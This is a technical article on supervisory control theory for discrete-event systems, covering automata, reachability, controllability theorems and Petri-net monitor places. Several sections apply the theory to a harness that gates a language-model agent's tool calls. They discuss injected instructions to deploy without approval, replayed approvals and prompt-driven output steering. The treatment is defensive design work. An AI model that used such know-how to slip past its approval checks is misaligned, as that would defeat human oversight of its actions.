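# Reachability and Controllability in Supervisory Control Theory, and Their Use in Designing Safe Autonomous Systems

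## Events, states and supervisors

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering that deals with discrete-event systems. The state of such a system changes only through instantaneous events, such as a machine breaking down, a network losing a packet or a customer joining a queue. An engineer can usually prevent some events but not others, and the theory works out which rules about the system's behaviour the engineer can still enforce, and how. Its two main ideas are reachability, which concerns the states the system can get into, and controllability, which concerns whether preventing events is enough to enforce a given rule.

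Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham began the theory in the early 1980s, with applications such as manufacturing in mind. Industrial use came slowly. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a short history of the field, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) write that realistic applications are still few, though their examples include a canal lock in Tilburg and the patient table of a magnetic resonance scanner, whose model has over six billion states. The same mathematics also appears in work on autonomous agents, including language models that call software tools.

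### The three-state machine

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, introduces the model with a machine that is idle, working or down. Four events move the machine between these states. *Start* takes it from idle to working, and *finish* takes it back to idle. *Breakdown* takes it from working to down, and *repair* takes it from down to idle. No other transitions are possible, so an idle machine cannot break down and a broken one must be repaired before it can start.

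The model represents the order of events but not their timing. It can express the rule that a repair must come between a breakdown and the next start, but a rule that the repair must come within an hour needs a timed version of the theory. Ramadge and Wonham defend this simplification for properties that should hold regardless of timing.

An automaton is the exact form of such a description. Cai (2024), in the introductory textbook *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, writes it as a list of five things, G = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, Qₘ). Q is the set of states and Σ the set of events. The transition function δ takes a state and an event and gives the next state, so that δ(idle, start) = working. It is a partial function because it has no value where an event is impossible. Of the machine's twelve state-event pairs, only four have a value. The initial state q₀ is idle. Qₘ is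 the set of marked states, which count as a completed task or an acceptable stopping point.

The designer chooses which states to mark, and the choice has no effect on what the machine can do. Ramadge and Wonham mark only the idle state, since a return to idle completes a work cycle. Cai's main example, a printer, is almost the same machine, but Cai also marks its working state because a printer in the middle of a job is in good order.

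A finite sequence of events is a string, and a set of strings is a language. Applying δ one event after another gives the state δ(q₀, s) that the automaton is in after the string s, if s is possible at all. The language that the automaton generates is the set of all possible strings:

L(G) = { s : δ(q₀, s) is defined }

For the machine, every string in L(G) consists of zero or more complete cycles, each either start–finish or start–breakdown–repair, possibly followed by an unfinished one (start alone or start–breakdown). The strings that end in a marked state form a smaller language, the marked language Lₘ(G), which here contains exactly the strings with no unfinished cycle.

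A prefix of a string is any initial part of it, including the empty string and the whole string. The prefix closure of a language is the set of all prefixes of its strings, and a language is prefix-closed if it equals its own closure. L(G) is always prefix-closed, because a sequence of events can occur only if its earlier parts occur first. The marked language usually is not. For example, the machine's marked language contains start–finish but not start alone. Every string the machine can generate is a prefix of some marked string, so the machine can always go on to complete its cycle. This property is called nonblocking.

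Cai requires the set of states to be finite, but Ramadge and Wonham allow it to be infinite because some simple rules need a counter without an upper limit, such as the rule that nobody takes more parts out of a buffer than have gone in. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, give a short proof for a similar rule, that a software agent never executes a task more often than a human has approved it. If m is smaller than n, the rule allows n executions after n approvals but not after m, so an automaton that enforces it must be in different states after m and after n approvals. Since this holds for every such pair, no finite number of states is enough. A designer can cap the count or switch to a Petri net, a related model that represents the state by the number of marks in each place. Each approval then adds a mark and each execution removes one.

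### Putting components together

Real systems have many parts, so engineers model each part as its own automaton and combine the automata with an operation called the synchronous product. Each state of the product combines one state from each part. An event that belongs to only one part changes only that part's state. An event that several parts share can occur only when each of them is in a state that permits it, and then they all change state together.

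Cai works through the case of the printer and its user, who share the events of starting a job, stopping it by hand and finishing it. Only the printer has the events of breakdown and repair, and only the user has the event of taking the printouts. The printer has three states and the user has two, but only four of the six combinations can arise. In the product, unlike in the printer's own automaton, no new job can start after one has finished until the user has taken the printouts, because the user's automaton does not permit it.

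If two automata have the same set of events, the language of their product is the intersection of their languages. This makes the product a natural way to impose a rule on a system, with one automaton for the system and another for the rule. However, the product can be very large. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, whose product has 5¹⁰ states, or about ten million.

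### What a supervisor does

So far the automaton runs by itself. To add control, Ramadge and Wonham divide the events into controllable ones, which an outside device can disable (prevent from happening at a given moment), and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. Their examples of uncontrollable events include breakdown and the loss of a packet in a communication channel. In Cai's printer example, starting, stopping by hand and repairing are controllable, while breaking down and finishing are uncontrollable. The events of the three-state machine can be divided the same way.

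Whether an event is controllable depends as much on the equipment available as on the event itself. In another of Cai's examples, a robot drives around a warehouse with traffic lights on some routes. A move to the right is controllable only where there is a light, so the model needs separate events for moves with and without one.

The uncontrolled system, with everything it could possibly do, is the plant. The device that disables events is the supervisor. Formally, a supervisor is a function f that takes the string of events seen so far and returns the set of events allowed next. One condition restricts it: for every string s, the set f(s) must contain all the uncontrollable events. The plant running under its supervisor is the closed loop, and two clauses define its language L(G, f):

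- the empty string belongs to L(G, f);
- a string s followed by an event σ belongs to L(G, f) exactly when s already belongs to it, σ is in f(s), and the plant can produce s followed by σ.

*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) still uses this definition essentially unchanged. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) changes it only by making the supervisor's choice depend on the events it can observe, which may not be all of them.

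Suppose the owner of the three-state machine wants to retire it after its first breakdown and repair. The supervisor allows every event until the first breakdown, then disables start from that point on. The closed loop can run through any number of start–finish cycles, possibly followed by start, breakdown and repair, after which the machine stays idle for good. The machine is idle both before the breakdown and after the repair, but the supervisor allows start only in the first case. This is why f takes the whole history as its argument and not just the plant's current state.

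In practice, the supervisor can keep track of a state instead of storing the history. For this rule it needs two states, one for "no breakdown yet" and one for "a breakdown has occurred". The start event is disabled in the second. The supervisor is then an automaton, and the closed loop is its synchronous product with the plant. The closed loop has four reachable states, because idle now occurs twice. Cai applies a slightly more complex rule to a printer that can also be sold. The printer must be repaired after its first breakdown and sold after its second, which increases its states from four to seven.

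A supervisor can also take the form of a list of conditions. Eclipse's *Module 3.1*, a lesson for users of a toolkit that computes supervisors, describes a bridge that opens for ships and a traffic light for the road. In two of the combined states, the light is green while the bridge is partly or fully open. One version of the supervisor is a copy of the plant with these two states removed. The other consists of two conditions: the bridge may begin to open unless it is closed and the light is green, and the light may turn green only when the bridge is closed and the light is red. Both versions produce the same closed loop, but for a plant with millions of states, an engineer could hope to read only the conditions.

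A basic supervisor can only disable events, not cause them. Wonham and colleagues explain that the founders chose the word "supervisor" for this reason, since a "controller" in ordinary control engineering forces things to happen. When several events are possible and allowed, the plant determines which one occurs, and the model assigns no probabilities to the outcome. For example, a supervisor can allow a broken machine to be repaired, but if nobody ever repairs it, the machine stays down and the supervisor has still done its job correctly. The basic theory can guarantee that certain sequences will not occur and, with nonblocking, that a way to finish remains open, but not that the plant will take it. Later extensions add events that a supervisor can cause.

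The restriction also means that a supervisor must sometimes act early. No supervisor can disable the breakdown event in a working machine, so the only way to ensure that the machine never breaks down is to disable the start event from the beginning. *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) gives the example of a child and a babysitter. Once the child is outside, the babysitter may be unable to stop it getting muddy. To keep the child clean, the babysitter must therefore forbid going out, although there is nothing wrong with going out in itself.

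### Why the plant and the supervisor are separate

The theory first appeared in print in *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1982), a paper from a workshop held in Rome the year before. The full journal version is *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987). It treats the plant as the generator of a language and builds the supervisor from an automaton that recognises the language the designer wants. The 1989 survey presented the results to a wider engineering audience.

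According to Wonham and colleagues, people who worked on discrete-event systems around 1980 had simulation, queueing models, Petri nets and various programming techniques, but no general method for deriving a controller. They wrote a design, checked it informally and tried again, often without clearly separating the controller from the system it controlled. Control engineers who worked with differential equations had always made that separation, and Ramadge and Wonham applied it to discrete-event systems. A designer can then describe what the system can do and, separately, what it is permitted to do, and compute the supervisor from the two descriptions. The 1989 survey calls this separation the main advantage of the model, but concedes that it can look artificial in some computer applications.

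At first, computer scientists found the automata trivial and control engineers found them irrelevant. A reviewer for a leading journal wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to receive the 1987 paper published it.

### When the plant is an autonomous agent

In supervisory control, an autonomous agent belongs to the plant, together with its surroundings, because the agent's behaviour needs restricting. This may seem odd, since the agent chooses its own actions and so looks like a controller. The supervisor is a separate component that receives the sequence of actions so far and returns the actions allowed next. De Giacomo and colleagues describe exactly this loop for agents written in a logic-based programming language.

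*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) applies supervisory control to an agent that learns by trial and error. In one example, a wheeled robot has a faulty motor drive that is likely to fail if the robot turns right twice in a row. A supervisor outside the learning algorithm removes the right turn from the available actions whenever the last action was a right turn. The turn may therefore be forbidden on one visit to a square and allowed on the next, depending on how the robot arrived. This matters because the usual guarantee that the agent will find the best policy requires it to keep trying every action in every state, which a permanent ban on an action in some square would prevent.

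Gu and Zhu classify the events and states of a language-model agent. Their example is an agent that prepares a software release. It plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a human's approval and deploys. The text it reads may contain an attacker's hidden instruction to deploy immediately. The agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable, since software outside the language model carries them out and can block them. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are uncontrollable. In the marked states, the task is complete, the agent has stopped without acting, or a human has taken over.

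The supervisor is part of a trusted component that sits between the language model and its tools and keeps its own record of the current state. When the model proposes a call, the component matches it to an event in the plant, then checks that the arguments are valid, that the event is possible in the current state, and that the supervisor allows it. The call goes ahead only if it passes every check. A request to deploy without approval fails however persuasive its wording, because the wording does not affect whether the event is possible.

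The plant describes what could happen, so it doesn't need to explain how the language model chooses what to propose. It includes an agent's proposals in the same way as a machine's breakdowns, as events that may or may not occur. Gu and Zhu can therefore prove their safety result, within the model, for every possible sequence of proposals, including those an attacker has dictated.

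## Reachability and forbidden states

Even the three-state machine can generate strings of any length, so a proof that covers every possible sequence of events can't check them one by one. It can check states instead, because safety depends only on the states that the strings lead to. If there are finitely many of these, a program can list them all.

### Searching forwards and backwards

A state q is reachable if some string leads to it from the initial state, that is, if δ(q₀, s) = q for some s in L(G). To find all the reachable states, a program starts with the set {q₀} and repeatedly adds every state that is one event away from a state already in the set, until nothing new appears. It needs to examine each transition only once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of transitions. If it explores the nearest states first and records the event that led to each, it can also print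 a shortest string to any state it finds.

Cai gives the example of a warehouse with six areas: the robot's station, two stretches of free space, the storage shelves, a drop-off point and a station for human workers. Suppose a door blocks the robot's route from the shelves to the human station. Starting from the robot's station, the search adds the two stretches of free space, then the shelves and the drop-off point, and then stops. The human station is still in the model, with an exit to the drop-off point, but no string leads into it.

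A backward search starts at a target set of states and follows the transitions in reverse to find every state from which some string leads to the target. If the target is the set of marked states, the states found are called coreachable. The only marked state in the warehouse is the drop-off point, and all six areas are coreachable, including the human station, because a robot placed there could still drive to the drop-off point. If the target is a set of forbidden states, the search finds every state from which the system could still enter one of them.

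### Three sets of reachable states

The result of a forward search depends on which events the program follows. If it follows all the events of the plant, it finds the states that the uncontrolled system can reach. If it follows only the events that a supervisor allows, it finds the states that the closed loop can reach. If it follows only uncontrollable events from some state, it finds the states that the system might still reach from there even if the supervisor disables every event it can.

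These three searches give different results in Cai's second version of the warehouse, which has traffic lights on some routes and two separate shelf areas. There is a light between the first shelf area and the human station. The robot must pass a light to enter the second shelf area, but there is none between that area and the human station. In the plant, the robot can reach the human station through either shelf area. Uncontrollable events alone can take it there from the second shelf area, but not from its starting point. In the closed loop, the robot can still reach the human station if the supervisor stops it only at the light after the first shelf area, but not if the supervisor also keeps it out of the second.

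A supervisor can only take transitions away, and it can never take away an uncontrollable one. The closed loop's reachable set therefore always lies between the other two:

reachable from q₀ by uncontrollable events alone ⊆ reachable in the closed loop ⊆ reachable in the plant

A supervisor that disables every controllable event gives the smallest possible set, and one that disables nothing gives the largest.

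A supervisor is safe when R ∩ B = ∅, where R is the set of states that the closed loop can reach and B is the set of forbidden states. Gu and Zhu use this definition for language-model agents. The definition does not depend on probability, so a forbidden state that the system would reach only through a very unlikely sequence of events counts as much as one that it would enter every day.

If a supervisor is unsafe, the search produces a string that leads to a forbidden state, and an engineer can replay it. If the supervisor is safe, the set R proves it. R contains the initial state, every allowed event from a member of R leads to a member of R, and no member is forbidden, so no string of any length can lead to a forbidden state. Any other set with these three properties would also prove safety, however the engineer found it. The lower bound on the closed loop also implies that no supervisor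 is safe if uncontrollable events alone can lead from the initial state to a forbidden one.

### Two users of one resource

Ramadge and Wonham model two independent users of a single resource as automata. Each user is idle, requesting or using, and cycles through these states via the events *request*, *begin* and *finish*. The product of the two automata has nine joint states and eighteen transitions, and every state is reachable.

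Suppose the resource can serve only one user at a time, so the designer forbids the joint state in which both are using it. Four events, a request and a begin from each user, are enough to reach this state. Each user's automaton is correct on its own, and the problem appears only when the two run together. Gu and Zhu mention the same failure among software agents, when two agents hold one lock and both work on a file or deployment slot that only one may use.

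If the begin events are controllable, the supervisor can disable each user's begin event while the other is using the resource. This removes the two transitions into the forbidden state and leaves the other eight states reachable.

If the users can take the resource without the supervisor's permission, only the requests are controllable. Once both users are requesting, uncontrollable events alone can lead to the forbidden state, so the supervisor must disable the second user's request until the first has finished. This leaves only five reachable states. The general method for computing a supervisor is based on removing states in this way until no uncontrollable event can lead out of those that remain.

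Ten such users have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. Ramadge and Wonham describe a way to avoid listing them all when the rule is that at most k components may be in certain states at once. If the components share no events, a program can check them one at a time to decide whether a supervisor can enforce the rule without removing any component's own behaviour. The running time is polynomial in the number and size of the components. However, Ramadge and Wonham cite a result that even a single shared event rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem.

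### From rules about history to rules about states

Suppose the designer adds the rule that the first user to request the resource is the first served. No set of forbidden states among the nine expresses this rule. For example, if user 1 requests the resource, then user 2 requests it, and then user 2 begins using it, the system moves from both users idle to user 1 requesting alone, then to both requesting, and finally to user 1 requesting while user 2 is using the resource. The last event breaks the rule, but each of these four states also occurs when the users keep it. The final state, for instance, also occurs when user 1 requests the resource while user 2 is already using it.

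Forbidding the transition instead of the state doesn't help either. When both users are requesting, user 2 should be allowed to begin only if it asked first, so the same transition is acceptable in some cases and not in others. The designer could forbid the state in which both are requesting. This would prevent queue-jumping, but only by preventing both users from waiting at once, and the supervisor would have to be able to disable requests.

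Two different histories lead to the same state, so the designer splits that state into two, "both requesting, user 1 first" and "both requesting, user 2 first". The system enters one or the other depending on who was already waiting when the second request came. The enlarged automaton has ten states. The supervisor disables user 2's begin event in the first of the two new states and user 1's in the second. To get a forbidden state in the strict sense, the designer can make the out-of-turn begin event lead to an extra state, "served out of turn", and forbid that state.

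The same method works for any rule that a finite automaton can check and that a definite event breaks, as it did for the machine that retires after its first breakdown. Some rules that matter for safety do not meet both conditions. For those that do, if the plant has m states and the automaton for the rule has n, their product has at most mn states. A decision that depended on the plant's history now depends only on the current state of the product.

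The extra memory can be large, because a strict queue has to distinguish every order in which the waiting users could have arrived. There are only two possible orders for two users, but 10! = 3,628,800 for ten.

### Counting with Petri nets

No finite automaton can enforce the rule that a software agent never deploys more times than a human has approved, but a Petri net can express the rule with a single number, the count of unused approvals.

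A Petri net consists of places and transitions. Each place holds a whole number of marks, and the state of the net, called its marking, is the list of these numbers. The transitions correspond to events. A transition t takes Pre(p, t) marks from each place p and puts Post(p, t) marks into it. It can occur only if every place holds at least as many marks as t takes from it. If M is the marking before t occurs and M′ the marking afterwards, then for every place p

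M′(p) = M(p) − Pre(p, t) + Post(p, t)

Most of the literature calls the marks "tokens", but Gu and Zhu avoid this word because language models already have tokens of another kind.

In the deployment example, one place holds the unspent approvals. The transition *approve* adds a mark to it and *deploy* takes one away. If the place starts with M₀ marks, then after a approvals and d deployments it holds M₀ + a − d. A place cannot hold a negative number of marks, so

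d ≤ M₀ + a

If the place starts empty, deployments can never exceed approvals. This argument covers strings of every length without listing any states. Listing them by forward search would never end, because the number of unused approvals has no upper limit and the reachable set is therefore infinite.

A place that enforces a rule in this way is called a monitor place. Gu and Zhu give the general construction, which goes back to earlier work on Petri nets. Let y(t) be the number of times that transition t has occurred, and suppose the rule has the form

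Σ η(t) y(t) ≤ β

where the weights η(t) are whole numbers and β is a whole number that is not negative. The monitor place starts with β marks. A transition with a positive weight takes that many marks from it, and one with a negative weight puts the corresponding number back. The place then always holds β − Σ η(t) y(t) marks, so the rule holds exactly when this number is not negative, which the net guarantees.

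The two users fit the same pattern if each begin event has weight 1, each finish event has weight −1, and β is 1. The monitor place then holds one mark while the resource is free and none while someone is using it. For ten users and a resource that can serve three at once, the designer needs only one place with three marks instead of a list of 59,049 states. The place counts users but does not record their order, so it cannot enforce the queue.

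Gu and Zhu distinguish between connecting the approval place so that *deploy* uses up a mark and connecting it so that *deploy* only tests for one. If *deploy* takes the mark and immediately puts it back, a single approval permits any number of deployments. The same happens when a program sets a variable called "approved" once and reads it repeatedly. An attacker could exploit this by replaying an old approval. Gu and Zhu also let each mark carry a cryptographic hash of the release that the human approved, so that the agent cannot use an approval of one release to deploy another.

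A monitor place blocks only transitions with positive weights, and only when they would break the rule. If all of these transitions are controllable, no correct supervisor can enforce this one rule more permissively. If one of them is uncontrollable, the place blocks an event in the model that can't be blocked in reality. Monitor places also can't handle a condition that an uncontrollable event may overturn. Gu and Zhu give the example of an incident that freezes all releases. In that case, the designer has to go back to searching through states.

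Such a search needs a finite reachable set, which a Petri net has exactly when the number of marks in each place is limited. A Petri net with these limits can model only behavior that a finite automaton can also model, though the net is often much more compact. Wonham and colleagues describe how to translate the net into an automaton by turning each place into a buffer with a fixed capacity and taking the synchronous product of the buffers. For example, a place that holds at most 100 approvals becomes an automaton with 101 states.

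### Deadlock, livelock and waiting

A system that never enters a forbidden state may still get stuck. The nonblocking property rules this out. An automaton is nonblocking if the backward search from the marked states finds every state that the forward search finds from the initial state, which a program can check. Unreachable states don't matter, since the system never enters them.

Cai adds a *dump* event that takes the printer from broken to a new state, junk. Junk is a deadlock because it is not marked and no event leaves it, so a printer that starts, breaks down and is dumped can never complete anything again. In a later chapter, Cai replaces junk with a state called sold. The transitions follow the same pattern, but sold is marked because the designer has decided that selling the printer is an acceptable way to finish. This makes the automaton nonblocking.

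A system can also keep executing events with no way to finish, which is called livelock. Cai constructs an example from two automata that share two events but need them in opposite orders. Each automaton is nonblocking by itself. In their product, neither shared event can occur, because the event each automaton needs first is one the other allows only later. Each also has a private event that it can repeat without changing state, so the product can execute these two events forever, but it cannot leave its initial state to reach a marked one. Wonham and colleagues warn that several supervisors enforcing different rules on one plant can likewise block the system together, even if each is correct on its own.

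A nonblocking system can still delay a user forever. Under the supervisor that only keeps the two users from using the resource at the same time, user 1 may request it and then wait while user 2 repeatedly finishes, requests and begins again. The system is nonblocking because it could return from any point to the state with both users idle, but user 1 may never get a turn. The queue rule prevents this. Once user 2 has finished and requested again, user 1 is ahead in the queue, and the only event that can happen next is user 1 beginning. At most three events of user 2 can come between user 1's request and its turn, although nothing forces the next event to happen.

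### Safe but useless supervisors

The easiest way to avoid forbidden states is to disable every controllable event. This gives the smallest reachable set that any supervisor can achieve, so it is safe if any supervisor is. But it is usually useless: Wonham and colleagues call such solutions trivial, and Gu and Zhu point out that an agent may never finish its task if all its proposals are refused.

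The nonblocking requirement excludes some of these supervisors. If a supervisor never lets either of the two users begin but cannot stop them from requesting, both may end up waiting forever. The closed loop is therefore blocking, because from there it cannot return to the state with both users idle, the only one that Ramadge and Wonham mark. But a supervisor that can also disable requests could keep the system in that state forever, and the closed loop would be both safe and nonblocking. A similar problem can arise with Gu and Zhu's agent. Its marked states include handing the task to a human, so a supervisor that allowed the agent only to hand over every task could pass both tests.

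For this reason, a supervisor should also be maximally permissive, meaning that it disables nothing that any other correct supervisor could allow. Eclipse lists this property among its toolkit's guarantees, along with nonblocking and never disabling an uncontrollable event. If the begin events are controllable and the only rule is that the two users never use the resource at the same time, the maximally permissive supervisor disables a user's begin event only while the other is using the resource.

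## When a rule is controllable

A supervisor can make the three-state machine retire after its first repair, but it cannot keep a working machine from breaking down. Ramadge and Wonham formalized this difference as a condition called controllability, which a program can check before anyone builds a supervisor.

### The condition

A specification K is the set of event sequences that the designer is willing to allow. Let L stand for L(G), the set of all strings the plant can generate, and Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

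K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

The symbols have the following meanings:

- K̄ is the prefix closure of K. It contains every string that is acceptable so far, because some continuation turns it into a member of K.
- K̄Σᵤ contains every string that consists of a member of K̄ followed by one uncontrollable event.
- The intersection with L keeps only those strings that the plant can really produce.
- The inclusion sign requires all the strings that are left to belong to K̄ again.

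A rule is controllable if, after any sequence it allows, it also allows every uncontrollable event that can happen next. In the lecture slides *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, Lima (2002) shortens this to "If you cannot prevent it, then it should be legal".

For a rule against breakdowns, K contains the machine's strings without a breakdown, including *start*. The plant can follow *start* with *breakdown*, which is uncontrollable, and start–breakdown is not in K̄, so the rule is not controllable. The retirement rule is controllable because the only event it forbids is *start*, which is controllable.

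Without the intersection with L, even the specification that allows everything the machine can do would count as uncontrollable, because K̄Σᵤ contains the string in which an idle machine breaks down. The plant cannot produce that string, so the supervisor does not need to prevent it.

The condition concerns only the next event, but it covers any number of uncontrollable events in a row, because the string is still allowed after each one and the condition applies again. When every event is controllable, Σᵤ is empty and every specification satisfies the condition. When no event is controllable, the supervisor cannot prevent anything, and the only nonempty prefix-closed specification within L that satisfies the condition is L itself.

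### The condition for sets of states

Many safety rules require the system to stay inside some set S of states. For such a rule, the condition is that no uncontrollable event leaves the set. For every state q in S and every uncontrollable event σ,

if δ(q, σ) has a value, then δ(q, σ) ∈ S

A rule may also forbid particular transitions between states of S, and it is then controllable only if all of those transitions are controllable. Cai compares two rules for the printer. The first forbids only stopping the printer by hand, and it is controllable because stopping by hand is a controllable event. The second removes the broken state, and it is not controllable because an uncontrollable breakdown leads from the working state out of S.

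The state form and the language form give the same answer if the system can reach every state of S without leaving S. Otherwise, the state form can fail because of a state that the closed loop never enters, so the designer should first remove such states from S.

For a rule about history, the program checks every reachable joint state of the plant and the rule's automaton. In each one, the rule must permit every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce. Cai's rule that the printer must be repaired after its first breakdown and sold after its second passes this test in all seven joint states. If the designer forbids the second breakdown instead, the rule fails in the state where the repaired printer is working again. Cai's software reports the number of that state, so the designer can see where the rule forbids an uncontrollable event.

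If the plant has m states and the automaton for the rule has n, the check takes time proportional to at most mn. Two prefix-closed rules can be checked separately, because if each is controllable, so is their combination. When a string obeys both rules and an uncontrollable event follows, each rule allows the longer string, so both together do. Ramadge and Wonham point out that this can save a lot of work. With a plant of 1,000 states and two rules of 50 states each, the separate checks involve at most 100,000 joint states in total, while combining the rules first could give 2.5 million.

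### When a supervisor exists

Controllability determines whether a suitable supervisor exists. Ramadge and Wonham give one theorem for everything the closed loop can do and another for the tasks it can complete. Both theorems assume a nonblocking plant.

**Theorem for prefix-closed behaviour.** Let K be a nonempty subset of L. There is a supervisor f with L(G, f) = K if and only if K is prefix-closed and controllable.

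Suppose first that such a supervisor exists. L(G, f) contains a nonempty string only if it also contains that string without its last event, so K is prefix-closed. To show that K is controllable, take any string s in K and any uncontrollable event σ that the plant can produce after s. The set f(s) must contain every uncontrollable event, so it contains σ. By the definition of the closed loop, s followed by σ belongs to L(G, f), which is K.

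Now suppose that K is prefix-closed and controllable. For each string s in K, define the supervisor by

f(s) = Σᵤ ∪ { σ : σ is controllable and sσ ∈ K }

After any other string, let it allow every event. This is a genuine supervisor, since it never disables an uncontrollable event. It remains to show that L(G, f) and K contain the same strings, which follows by induction on their length:

1. Both contain the empty string, K because it is nonempty and prefix-closed.
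2. Suppose that both contain the same strings of length n, and let sσ be a string of length n + 1 in L(G, f). Then s is in L(G, f) and therefore in K. If σ is controllable, the supervisor allowed it only because sσ is in K. If σ is uncontrollable, sσ is in K because K is controllable.
3. Conversely, let sσ be a string of length n + 1 in K. Then s is in K, because K is prefix-closed, and therefore in L(G, f). The plant can produce sσ, and f(s) contains σ whether it is controllable or not. So sσ is in L(G, f).

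This half of the proof uses controllability only once, in step 2, when σ is uncontrollable. The supervisor cannot disable σ, so the specification must already contain the longer string.

The proof also provides the supervisor because, as Lima explains, an automaton that generates K can serve as one. However, the synchronous product of the plant and a rule exists even when the rule is not controllable, and in that case it does not describe a possible closed loop. For example, combining the three-state machine with an automaton that never permits *breakdown* produces a machine that never breaks down, but no supervisor could make the real machine behave that way.

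**Theorem for marked behaviour.** Let K be a nonempty subset of the marked language Lₘ. A supervisor f exists that makes the closed loop nonblocking with marked language K if and only if K is controllable and K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K.

The extra equation means that if a prefix of an allowed string already counts as a completed task in the plant, K must include that prefix too. Suppose the designer of the three-state machine wants to count only strings with at least one full cycle as complete. Every string the machine can generate is a prefix of such a string, so K̄ equals L and K is controllable. But K violates the equation because it excludes the empty string, which is in K̄ ∩ Lₘ since the machine starts in a marked state. No supervisor can fix this by disabling events, because the initial state stays marked.

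The proof uses the supervisor built earlier for K̄. Its closed loop generates K̄, so its marked language is K̄ ∩ Lₘ, which is K. The closed loop is nonblocking because every string in K̄ is a prefix of one in K. Conversely, a nonblocking closed loop with marked language K must generate K̄, so by the theorem for prefix-closed behaviour, K̄ is controllable, and therefore so is K. The equation K = K̄ ∩ Lₘ then follows from the definition of the marked language.

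For marked behaviour, checking two rules separately is not enough, because every prefix they share must also lead to a complete string they share. Lima illustrates the problem with two philosophers who each need the same two forks to eat. One supervisor per fork ensures that only one philosopher holds it at a time, but together the supervisors still allow each philosopher to pick up one fork and wait forever for the other.

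### A robot near a danger zone

*Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) presents a small example with a known plant before turning to supervisors built from recorded data. A robot moves between eight locations, numbered 0 to 7. It starts at 0, and its goal, 7, is the only marked state. Location 6 is dangerous and location 3 is a dead end. The events a, b, c, e and f are controllable moves. The event d is an uncontrollable disturbance from the environment that can push the robot from 1 to 5 or from 4 to 6.

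The robot can reach the goal safely by three routes:

- a, c, b, through locations 1 and 4;
- a, d, f, through locations 1 and 5;
- b, c, f, through locations 2 and 5.

The designer's first specification allows all three, so K = {acb, adf, bcf}. Its prefix closure K̄ has nine members: the empty string, a, b, ac, ad, bc, acb, adf and bcf. The plant can produce d after only two of them, a and ac. After a, this gives ad, which is in K̄. After ac, it gives acd, which takes the robot to the danger zone and is not in K̄. The specification is therefore not controllable, even though none of its strings enters the danger zone.

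A smaller specification, {adf, bcf}, is controllable. Its prefix closure has seven members. The uncontrollable event d can follow only one of them, a, and the resulting string ad is allowed. Checking states instead of strings gives the same results. The three routes use every location except 3 and 6, and d leads out of this set from location 4. If location 4 is removed, no uncontrollable event leads out of the remaining five.

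The supervisor for the smaller specification disables c and e when the robot is at location 1. Disabling e keeps the robot out of the dead end, and disabling c keeps it out of location 4. Location 4 is safe in itself and one move from the goal, but once the robot is there, the supervisor can neither prevent the disturbance nor make the robot move before it comes. The supervisor's last chance to keep the robot safe is therefore at location 1, one event before the dangerous step.

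Making the robot safe in this way removes the route through location 4, however rarely the disturbance occurs there. At location 1, the only event left is the disturbance d, so a robot that begins with a has to wait for d to push it towards the goal. The closed loop still counts as nonblocking, because d can happen. A designer who doesn't want to depend on d could disable a at the start and allow only the route b, c, f, which is also controllable. Liu and colleagues keep both routes because together they form the largest controllable part of the original specification.

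### Other meanings of controllability

In the control theory of continuous systems, a system is usually called controllable, in the sense Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960, if some input can steer it from any state to any other. This is a property of the system alone, whereas Ramadge and Wonham's controllability is a property of a specification in relation to a plant. It concerns whether the system can be kept within the specification, so Komenda and Masopust, in the essay *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, compare it to the invariant spaces of geometric control theory. The three-state machine fails Kalman's condition, because a supervisor cannot cause a breakdown and so cannot steer the machine into the down state, but the retirement rule is still controllable in Ramadge and Wonham's sense.

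Research on generative models mostly uses the steering sense. According to *Taming AI Bots* (2023), a well-trained language model can produce any meaningful sentence with some probability, so it counts as controllable only if a user can make it reach a particular meaning almost surely. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) call a language model "output controllable" if, for every initial text and every possible output, some prompt produces that output. They tested a more limited version on Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, using starting texts from Wikipedia and prompts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words). At least 97% of the time, some prompt produced the correct next token. For the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability, the figure was at least 85%. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely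 outputs the most likely.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) estimate which outputs users can get through dialogue with models that produce text or images. They measure a chosen property of the output, such as its length or formality, and call the model controllable on a set of values if users can reach all of them from every initial prompt. They sample the model's behaviour and bound the chance of missing a value that occurs often enough. They found that models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results depended heavily on the model, task and setting.

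This kind of controllability can reduce safety, because an attacker can also use prompts to produce harmful output. Supervisory control treats the model's responses to prompts as part of the plant, so a rule against unapproved deployments can be controllable even if an attacker can make the model propose anything.

In everyday speech, a machine is controllable if people can direct it, correct it and switch it off. A controllable specification does not guarantee any of this. Cai's rule that nobody may stop the printer by hand is controllable because a supervisor can disable the stop event, and a supervisor that enforces the rule takes control away from the printer's user. A designer can use the condition to check whether a supervisor can enforce a rule, but not to judge whether the rule is good or who should choose it.

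### When one command has several outcomes

The automata so far have been deterministic, so an event leads from a given state to at most one next state. In a nondeterministic automaton, the same event can lead to any of several next states. Nondeterminism is a natural way to model a command with more than one possible outcome. It also arises when a designer leaves events that the supervisor cannot see out of the model.

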